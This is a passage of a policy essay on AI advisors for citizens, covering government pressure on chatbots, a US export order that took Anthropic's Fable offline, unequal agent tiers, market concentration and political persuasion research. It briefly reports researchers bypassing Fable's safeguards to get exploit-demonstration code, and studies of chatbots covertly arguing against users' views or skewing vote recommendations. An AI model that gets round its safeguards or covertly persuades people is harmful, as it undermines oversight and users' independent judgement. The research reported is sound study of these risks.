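State officials can pressure a company without buying anything from it. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He objected to how chatbots responded when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he complained that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last. Bailey suggested this might break a state law against deceptive business practices, and demanded all internal records on how the companies select or censor what goes into their models.

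A consumer protection law can reasonably stop a company from advertising a deliberately slanted advisor as neutral. But Bailey treated a ranking of presidents as a factual claim that the chatbots had got wrong. People can agree on everything Trump did about Israel and still rank him differently. If an attorney general can call such a ranking deceptive, he could also call an advisor deceptive for telling Ruth that the tax was on balance a good idea.

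FIRE, a free speech group, says no lawsuit followed but that the threat no doubt put considerable pressure on the company whose answers FIRE discusses. Kazaryan and Haek note that Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for informally pressing social media companies to suppress speech. Changing a few answers may be cheaper for a company than fighting a state, and its users wouldn't know why the answers had changed.

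The First Amendment probably prevents a state from openly ordering private advisors to be neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court's majority concluded that states have no valid interest in "changing the balance of speech" on a platform, as the Civitas Institute recounts. Several justices were more sceptical about how much of platforms' activity counts as expression. AEI, a think tank, expects courts to strike down laws that impose viewpoint neutrality on chatbots but to be more lenient about disclosure rules. An early ruling partly supports this prediction. According to LawAI, a court refused to suspend California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data, but examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules.

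Nobody can be sure what governments can demand of advisors they do not run, because courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the first federal judge to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the case settled. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that the Supreme Court is moving towards a narrower view of the amendment, and cites a ruling that upheld age checks on pornography sites. That ruling gives only weak support to rules on political advice, since keeping children off a website is very different from telling a company which opinions its product may express.

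The government has more freedom as a customer, though *Velazquez* might stop it from restricting what an advisor it paid for could argue on a citizen's behalf.

### China, the European Union and India

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than neutrality. These services may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

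In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for these duties in a technical document. Each provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that refuses every political question therefore fails too, because regulators want advisors to discuss politics in the approved way.

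In January 2025, the American testing company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure is a poor measure of ordinary use. DeepSeek would probably discuss Ruth's tax freely. A citizen in China who wanted the strongest argument against a national policy would have much more trouble getting it, and switching providers wouldn't help, because every licensed competitor follows the same rules.

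The European Union regulates risk more than opinion. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Guidelines from 2024 recommend that these services guard against AI-generated falsehoods and direct voters to official sources. These duties apply most clearly to AI answers inside a large search engine, and less clearly to a separate advisor that reads a person's email and fills out their forms.

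The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but these duties haven't taken effect yet. A company that sells a voting advisor may well fall within the definition. But the word "intended" leaves a large gap, because a company that sells a household assistant can say it never intended to influence votes, even if millions of people ask it how to vote. Neither law requires equal treatment of parties. The European inquiries into Grok that PBS mentions concerned antisemitic content and sexualised images, not advice to voters.

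Governments can put pressure on AI providers without passing a law, as India's did in 2024. In February, Gemini was asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and said that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A minister said the answer broke India's rules for online services. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable AI models and to ensure their models didn't threaten the electoral process. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later after an outcry. By then Google had announced that Gemini would stop answering many election questions in India, a policy it was also adopting elsewhere. The policy was neutral in the second sense, and it also kept Gemini from giving more answers the government disliked.

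Supporters of regulation have a strong argument that if every provider shares a slant, users can't escape it by switching, and an elected government is the obvious body to step in. But TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most such rules, says that conservatives and liberals alike should recoil at the thought of their opponents dictating what AI may say. I find that persuasive against rules about which answers are acceptable, but much less so against rules that make companies disclose the instructions they give their AI, allow outside testing and announce changes. A hostile official could still abuse disclosure rules by demanding records only from companies that annoyed him, but he couldn't use them to dictate Ruth's answer.

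### How a government order took Fable offline

A government can also control advice by making the advisor unavailable. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that US export controls took Claude Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Company and government statements confirm this but add that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell who was foreign.

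On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. It received the US government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order immediately barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from accessing either model, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

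Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government didn't publish the order, but an official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

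On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that he withdrew them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

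Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Everything Anthropic has disclosed about the changes concerns cybersecurity. Nothing in the public statements suggests that officials asked for different political answers, though in another setting "alignment" with US interests could mean political obedience.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, until this order, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also long advised that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. But access returned within three weeks, and courts rarely settle a new legal question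 that quickly.

Governments need some power of this kind, because a dangerous model shouldn't stay online during a legal dispute. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The same power could do a lot of damage during an election, even if officials gave no political reason for using it. If an order like this one came on the Friday before the vote on the data-centre tax, Ruth might lose her advisor until the result was in, even though she is a citizen and the order wasn't aimed at her.

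Checking everyone's nationality would have kept Fable running for Americans, but it would have linked each person's identity to their political questions and still cut off foreign residents who needed help with a tax dispute. A backup model would be a better precaution. Anthropic's older models still worked, so a provider that stored Ruth's notes separately could have moved her to one of them the same evening. A statute could also require the government to give its reasons to a judge within a few days, or sooner if an election is near.

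## Whether all citizens get equally capable advisors

In June, Fable disappeared for all its users at once, but more often citizens will have unequal advisors because some can pay for better ones. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides this problem into availability, quality and quantity. An advisor sold in Ruth's county isn't available to her if she can't afford it or it doesn't work in her language. Quality covers how well the advisor reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how hard it pushes in a negotiation, and which outside systems it can use. Quantity is the number of agents one person can run at once. Ruth's electricity company could have a hundred agents looking for weaknesses in her complaint while her only agent was still drafting it.

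The capability gap between people's advisors depends on both how good the advisors are and how many each person has. Sharp and colleagues argue that inequality between agents differs from earlier gaps in technology because people can hand over whole tasks to many agents at once, and those agents then compete directly. For example, a tenant's agent might have to negotiate with her landlord's, which their word processors never did.

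### What people get at each price

Medina (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gratis* that free ChatGPT users in Mexico can already send as many text messages as they like, but soon reach separate limits on files, voice and in-depth research. On such a plan, Ruth could ask her advisor about the data-centre tax all evening, but she might run out of file uploads before she had shared the county's whole fiscal analysis.

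Paying customers get agents that do more of the work. The $20 plan now includes Dots, but 송 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* that only Pro subscribers can text theirs. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month. Each higher tier allows more use, and only the $500 tier includes the fastest mode.

OpenAI has sold extra computing power as better advice for two years. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) offered subscribers a version of its best model that thought for longer and gave better answers to the hardest problems. In December 2026, the company starts measuring use of its Plus, Pro and Business plans in tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, advanced models and complex tasks generally use up more of the allowance. Subscribers who reach the limit can wait, upgrade or buy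 credits. If two people reach it at ten o'clock with benefits appeals due at midnight, the one who can afford to upgrade or buy credits can keep working.

Some models can't be bought, because developers keep them for organisations they trust. Axios describes a hierarchy that runs from free users up to insiders who test models the public can't use. OpenAI showed its Sol model to selected partners before releasing it more widely, and Anthropic still restricts Mythos. Ruth loses little by not having Mythos, since it differs from Fable mainly in having fewer safeguards. Early access could matter more in politics. If the data-centre operators had a much better model than anyone else for the last month of the campaign, its public release after the vote would come too late to help the tax's supporters.

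Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. In July, Axios reported more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December figures as over 100 million and 1.2 billion, about one in twelve. The December count includes business subscriptions, which the July count left out. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts business payers in February at over 9 million. Adding them raises the July share to about one in fifteen, so the share still grew, but by less than the unadjusted figures show.

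Many people who don't pay only want a recipe or a quick answer, and they can also use Muse, which Meta offers free for most purposes. The share of people who pay doesn't show how many others are worse off with only the basic service. Finding that out requires giving similar people different agents and comparing the results.

### An office market with two kinds of agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without asking the volunteers for approval.

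Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know this. Afterwards they exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

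People with Opus did better. In the mixed markets, they completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across all four markets and estimated that an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

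The volunteers hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

With so few people, this is weak evidence that they couldn't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. But Anthropic gave the volunteers an advantage by showing them their results from all four markets side by side, while an ordinary customer like Ruth would see only the price her own agent got.

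The price differences were statistically significant, but the group was small and unusual. The volunteers all worked for one AI company, knew they were trading with colleagues, and were mostly selling cheap things they no longer wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have overstated the price effect, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities. Anthropic sells both models, so it had some commercial interest in finding that the stronger one was worth having.

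The loss on each item was small, but it would add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone with the weaker agent buys 50 such items a year and sells 50:

50 × $2.45 + 50 × $2.68 = $256.50

A person with the weaker agent would lose about $257 a year on trades worth roughly $2,000. If the stronger agent came with a $20-a-month plan, upgrading would cost her $240 a year and leave her about $17 better off. Someone who traded half as much would lose money by upgrading, while someone who traded twice as much would gain over $270. Upgrading would therefore most benefit people who already have the most to buy and sell.

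Upgrading would also stop paying off if everyone did it. Anthropic estimates that giving the seller the stronger model raises the price by $2.68 and giving it to the buyer lowers the price by $2.45, so if both had it, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Together, the buyer and seller would pay the provider $480 a year and trade at almost the same prices as before, although they might complete a few more deals.

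### What makes an agent a better bargainer

Other experiments support the finding that stronger models get better prices. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain over supply contracts. GPT-5.2 made a profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini made $680.

The same study found large differences between the best models of different companies. Gemini 3 Pro earned $587 selling to the Chinese model Qwen3-Max, which earned $315 selling to Gemini. Some models were more generous to buyers than others. If a government gave every citizen a leading model but let them choose the company, some could still end up with much weaker bargainers. A generous agent might suit a person who wants to stay on good terms with her neighbours, as long as she knows the agent is generous.

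However, a more capable model doesn't necessarily use its advantages. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents that were told what the other side wanted understood the information but didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models mostly ignored how strong their position was. Sellers who badly needed a deal still opened very high, and models often conceded more when they were in the stronger position. An agent like that could waste the advantage of a tenant who had three other flats to choose from.

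Opening offers may also explain part of the gap between Opus and Haiku in Project Deal. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. If much of the gap comes from asking too little at the start, a provider could narrow it cheaply by giving weaker agents better price information. This would work less well against an opponent that had learned to discount high opening offers.

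All these experiments used models that are now old, and none involved a court case or a political campaign. With newer models, the gap between the best and the rest may have closed or widened.

### When a rival's advisor matters

An explanation of a ballot measure helps Ruth just as much even if her neighbour has a better one. She can vote sensibly if her advisor can read the fiscal analysis, describe the likely effects on schools and bills, and ask what she cares about. But in a negotiation, her result also depends on the other side's advisor.

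A guaranteed minimum would therefore help her more with the ballot than with a dispute. Economists often model contests by giving each side a share that depends on its relative strength. Let *r* be the strength of Ruth's advisor and *s* the strength of her electricity company's. Her share of the money in dispute is then

*r* / (*r* + *s*)

Suppose they are arguing over $300, with *r* at 2 and *s* at 8. Ruth gets a fifth, or $60. If the state guarantees her an advisor with a strength of 4, her share rises to a third, or $100. But if the company responds by doubling its own strength to 16, her share falls back to $60. The stronger advisor would have helped her understand the ballot whatever the company did.

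The formula is too pessimistic for some disputes. Once both sides have found every relevant rule and checked the meter readings, a more powerful model adds little, and a judge is supposed to decide on the facts. A minimum level of capability can also prevent the worst losses. Clarence Gideon needed a lawyer, though not the best one in Florida, to be acquitted at his second trial. Similarly, a basic advisor can help a tenant by noticing that a new lease would take away the right to repairs.

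Ruth may also face competition when she reads about the tax, because the operators could use their agents to write misleading material. Her advisor would then need to be good enough to detect it. The table sorts some of the tasks an advisor might do by how much the other side's advisor affects the result.

| Task | What a stronger rival could do | What could help besides a minimum |
|---|---|---|
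| Understanding the ballot | Produce misleading claims that are harder to spot | Reliable sources that any advisor can read |
| Claiming an undisputed benefit | Nothing, because there is no rival | Simpler forms |
| Bargaining over rent | Get the landlord a higher price | Published rents, or tenants who bargain together |
| Going to court | Find more arguments and evidence | Page limits and experts whom the judge appoints |
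| Lobbying on the tax | Send far more submissions | Officials who weigh arguments instead of counting them |

In lobbying, the number of agents can matter as much as their quality. Sharp and colleagues warn that people with many agents could overwhelm public consultations. Suppose 500 residents each send the county one comment on the tax, and the operators' agents send 50,000 in different styles. A free advisor would help residents write better comments, but those comments would still be less than 1% of the total. Accepting one comment per person, or answering each distinct argument once, could fix this more easily than buying everyone a hundred agents.

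### Minimum or equality

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would treat an AI agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to make a real difference, though some people could still buy better ones. Societies already accept this kind of inequality in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether access to agents should meet a stricter standard, since a rich person can multiply agents in a way she can't multiply lawyers.

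For advice about voting, citizens probably don't need equally capable advisors if every advisor meets a high enough minimum standard. The state would have to base that standard on what the advisor can do, such as read a whole budget and explain both sides accurately. A poor model could easily meet a standard that guaranteed only a certain number of messages.

For disputes, the state would have to address the gap between citizens' agents. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how agents from different price tiers perform against each other. A regulator could use such tests to require that the guaranteed agent lose no more than, say, 5% to the best agent on sale in a standard set of negotiations. It would need to repeat the tests whenever a better model came out, and the cost might be hard to predict. The earlier suggestion to tie the budget for public advisors to what the county spends on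 its own AI follows the same principle but covers only disputes with the county.

Another approach is to match people whose agents are about equally good. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals for credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, though it says the solution is unlikely to come easily. Matching could work in a large market for second-hand bikes, where a buyer can go to another seller. It wouldn't help Ruth in a dispute with her landlord or the electricity company, because she can't choose a different opponent. The credentials could also do harm, since sellers could use them to identify customers with weak agents and overcharge them.

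Caps on the strongest agents would protect people like Ruth at little cost to the state, but Sharp and colleagues warn that they could hold back innovation. A narrow cap would be easier to defend. For example, a court could limit how many documents each side files in a small claim without stopping anyone from using the same model to design a drug.

### Whether falling costs will close the gap

Krier expects the problem to shrink as agents get cheaper. He writes that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies tomorrow. This is convincing when the value of the advice doesn't depend on how good a rival's advice is. Once an advisor can explain the tax well for a few cents, a free plan can include that explanation, and Ruth gains little from a more expensive plan.

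It is less convincing for disputes, because the other side's costs fall too. If each dollar buys ten times as much strength, *r* becomes 20 and *s* becomes 80, and Ruth still gets a fifth. She would benefit only if the company had no use for the extra strength or decided to save the money.

The people who want the most from AI evidently keep finding uses for more of it, even as it gets cheaper. OpenAI's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month in December 2024 and costs $500 now. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions for nearly three weeks because of high demand for GPT-6 Astra. When the plan returned, its allowance was worth about half as much as before, measured at the prices OpenAI charges software developers. OpenAI says that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour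 cap should make up for this.

Lower costs can also take a long time to reach everyone. Axios reports that by 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms, because companies had little to gain from running wires to scattered customers. Federal loans eventually closed the gap. AI advisors should spread faster, since anyone with a phone and a connection can use one, and companies can serve a remote farm as cheaply as a city flat.

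Krier's comparison with a billionaire's phone holds for part of the market. A dentist who pays OpenAI $500 a month gets the same plan as a billionaire, and both may get the same explanation of a ballot measure as someone who pays far less. But a billionaire, who would gain little from a thousand phones, could rent a thousand agents, give them different tasks and hire people to check their work. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that extra agents can improve results, especially on hard problems, although the gains are much smaller when the agents are too alike.

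Krier's better reply is that ordinary people can bargain as a group, as his residents do with a factory. The factory then can't single out the weakest bargainer. The residents' strength comes from being able to refuse together, so they don't need the cleverest agents. A coalition needs people with the same complaint, though. Ruth could join other customers who thought the electricity company's tariff was unfair, but if the company had misread only her meter, she would be on her own.

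### How agents could narrow older gaps

Citizens had unequal access to advice before AI agents. The data-centre operators have always been able to hire lawyers and lobbyists, while Ruth has relied on leaflets and her brother. If agents help both sides but give Ruth expert help for the first time, the gap between them could shrink even though the operators have better agents.

Sharp and colleagues think that well-managed public agents could widen access to public services by filling out forms and finding unclaimed benefits. This could especially help poorer households, because paperwork burdens them more. Consumer agents could also compare prices and warn about misleading offers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users, but leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than existing inequalities.

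Several studies cited by Sharp and colleagues found that AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced workers, bringing them closer to their more experienced coworkers. But the workers in those studies used AI as a tool in their own work. When an agent does the whole job, the result may depend less on who uses it and more on which agent they can afford.

People who gain the most from an advisor may also be hurt the most when it fails. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few other resources are likely to rely more on their agents. If Ruth's advisor misses a deadline, she may lose a month's benefits, while a richer person's accountant might catch the same mistake. An advisor that explained its reasoning and taught her how the benefits system worked would leave her less exposed to its mistakes.

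### Skill and language

Two people with identical advisors may still get unequal help. In Anthropic's Project Deal, instructions made little difference. Volunteers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't sell significantly more items or pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. This suggests that a citizen needn't be an expert at instructing an advisor. But Anthropic notes that a study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's characteristics and instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

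Knowing what to ask for may matter more than phrasing it well. Axios reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, mostly to look up basic information, and concludes that most people don't know what to do with more advanced systems even when they are free. Someone who has never heard of a benefit won't ask her advisor to apply for it. An agent that notices opportunities on its own could make up for this, but ChatGPT users have to pay for Dots, which is such an agent. Texting the agent requires paying for Pro, although the people who would find texting easiest may be those least comfortable with complicated apps.

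Even a single free service can give better answers in one language than in another. The Zurich chatbot that Liip tested, for example, answered one question much worse in English than in German. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes growth across regions and languages, and Sharp and colleagues think ChatGPT has spread in poorer countries partly because people can use it in everyday language, but rising use doesn't show that the answers are equally good.

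Measuring allowances in tokens could add to the problem. Models often split text in less widely used languages into more tokens than the same text in English. Suppose a document takes 10,000 tokens in English and 20,000 in a resident's own language. She would pay the same price as her English-speaking neighbour, but her allowance would run out after half as many documents. A provider could correct for this by setting a larger allowance for her language. A county that paid for advisors could check the quality of their answers. It could ask each advisor the same questions about the tax in every language residents speak, and have fluent speakers mark the replies.

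## What follows if most citizens rely on the same few advisors

Giving all citizens the same advisor would be the simplest way to make their advisors equally good, but they would also share its mistakes. A slant in its advice too small for a citizen to notice could move thousands of people in the same direction on the same day.

### Three companies with most of the users

By June 2026, ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users (46.4% of the total), Google's Gemini 662 million (27.7%) and Claude 245 million (10.3%). Every other company had less than 5%, though Meta hadn't yet launched Muse. In October, Google's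 parent company, Alphabet, said Gemini had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land.

The market looks much more concentrated if analysts count sessions instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers six chatbots, which together had 76 billion sessions in September. Both estimates could be right, because someone who opens Gemini once a month and ChatGPT ten times a day counts as one user of each. Sessions are probably the better guide to influence, although some, such as those about recipes, are unlikely to affect how anyone votes.

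Many people also use an assistant they never looked for. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, note that search engines and messaging apps such as WhatsApp now include one. Competition law has begun to address this. In September 2025 the judge in the US government's search monopoly case against Google barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, but still let it pay for placement. A phone maker can therefore offer a rival, but the default assistant will still reach everyone who never changes the settings.

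Citizens have fewer independent advisors to choose from than brands. Malta's free subscriptions let people pick between OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, but Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

### How shared slants add up

Suppose 100,000 people will vote on the data-centre tax and all of them consult an advisor. Each advisor has a slight slant, equally likely to be for or against the tax, that makes one in a hundred of its users switch sides. If everyone uses the same advisor, 1,000 people switch in the same direction, a shift of one percentage point.

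If there are *n* equally popular advisors, and each slant is independent of the others, some of the slants cancel out. Let *X*ᵢ be +1 if advisor *i* favours the tax and −1 if it opposes it. The net shift, in points, is

(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*

The net shift averages zero over many votes and has a variance of 1/*n*, so its typical size is 1/√*n* points. With three advisors, the typical shift is about 0.58 points, or 580 people. With forty, it is about 0.16 points, or 160 people. But if all forty run on one model with one slant, the shift is still a full point, or 1,000 people.

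Real advisors differ in popularity. If their shares of users are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the typical shift becomes √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …). Sensor Tower's shares give about 0.55, close to the result for three equally popular advisors. Graphite's estimate gives a little over 0.8, which is not much better than the 1 for a single advisor.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because companies train their models on many of the same documents. If the slants of any two advisors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical shift with equal shares is

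√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*)

When *ρ* is 0.25, the shift is 0.71 points with three advisors and 0.52 points with forty. Adding more advisors would never bring it below 0.5 points.

The calculation also assumes that slants are equally strong, that people don't choose advisors for their politics, and that neighbours don't talk each other out of bad advice. It covers only the result of the vote. With forty independent advisors, slants have still moved 1,000 people, even though most of those shifts cancel out.

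### Whether advisors make the same mistakes

The Japanese result that Hall describes is the best evidence that rival companies' models can lean the same way. In the week before the election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall (2026, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*) asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose one of eleven parties for each of 36,300 invented voters. Most of these voters had a single stated opinion. If the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Communists rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on that issue. Four stronger models, including one from Anthropic, showed the same pattern in March.

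Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources available to the models, since major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers while the Communist Party's paper is free online. When asked to sort web addresses into journalism and public relations, the models often classed the party's paper as journalism.

Some of their own results suggest this is only part of the explanation. One version of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, yet had one of the strongest tilts towards the Communists. When the researchers turned off web search after the election, the tilt became much weaker in two of the four models they retested but persisted in the other two. Those two models must have learned the tilt in training, perhaps partly from the same freely available pages. Letting advisors read more newspapers would probably help, but it might not remove the tilt.

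The models disagreed more when the invented voter had no stated opinion. Two of them refused to name a party more than half the time, while one version of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democrats in about half its answers. The correlation between advisors can therefore be high on one question and low on another, so no single value of *ρ* works for politics in general.

The Dutch data protection authority found a different pattern when it compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides before the Netherlands voted in October 2025. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the shares at 30% for the PVV and 25% for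 GroenLinks-PvdA. According to AlgoSoc, other parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly appeared even when an invented voter's views matched theirs perfectly. The authority didn't think this was deliberate.

The simple calculation would miss most of this effect. Recommendations for the far right and the left nearly cancel out, so the average voter barely moves, but the parties in between lose support. A regulator that checked only for a lean to the left or right could pass all four chatbots.

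A shared advisor can also make most of its users better informed while favouring one party overall. Atkinson and Saproza told Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025 thought about taxes and spending, immigration and climate change. Gemini picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases, and one further away in about 12%. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

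But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these voters. A standard formula, using experts' ratings of the parties, recommended it to 19% or 20%. Most of the extra recommendations went to people for whom the formula recommended the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. If a tenth of German voters followed Gemini instead of the formula, the AfD's national share would be about one percentage point higher. A three-issue test can't show whom anyone should vote for, but each of those voters would have received a plausible answer, and none could have seen the combined effect on the national vote.

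### How far advice moves people

An advisor's slant matters only if people act on it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

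Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because no one has to argue about politics with a chatbot.

Many other experiments show that AI is persuasive when people do have the argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters, apparently because it produced more information more quickly. After coaching, the debaters could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect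 remained a month later.

The AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that just discussed the subject, and found no measurable effect from the ordinary discussions. This is reassuring about mild, unintended slants, but less so about a provider that wants a particular result.

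Ruth's question about the tax falls somewhere between the covert and open conditions. She raises the subject herself and wants a recommendation, but she doesn't expect the advisor to be campaigning. Suppose half the county's voters ask the same advisor. If the covert figure applied to them, the result would shift by about half a point, which could decide only a very close vote. If the open figure applied, the result would shift by about 10 points, which could decide most contested votes, though perhaps only 4 points would remain after a month.

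In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, there should be signs of it by now, and he finds none. This is evidence against the largest estimates, but weaker evidence against a small shift that nearly everyone shares. Researchers detect influence by comparing people exposed to it with people who weren't, and if the whole county used one advisor, they would have no unexposed group there to compare.

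### An advisor that someone has trusted for years

No study has measured a personal advisor's influence over several years. Muse and Dots have existed only since September, so nobody has used either for long.

There are two reasons to expect more influence than in the eight-week experiment. Someone whose advisor has won three benefits appeals for her has good grounds to trust it, and may extend that trust to what it says about politics. People also seem to argue less with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

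That finding might not carry over to an advisor with a memory. If Ruth has seen her advisor change its recommendations after she corrected it, she may argue with it as she would with a friend. She may also have learned where it tends to be wrong, as regular readers of a newspaper do.

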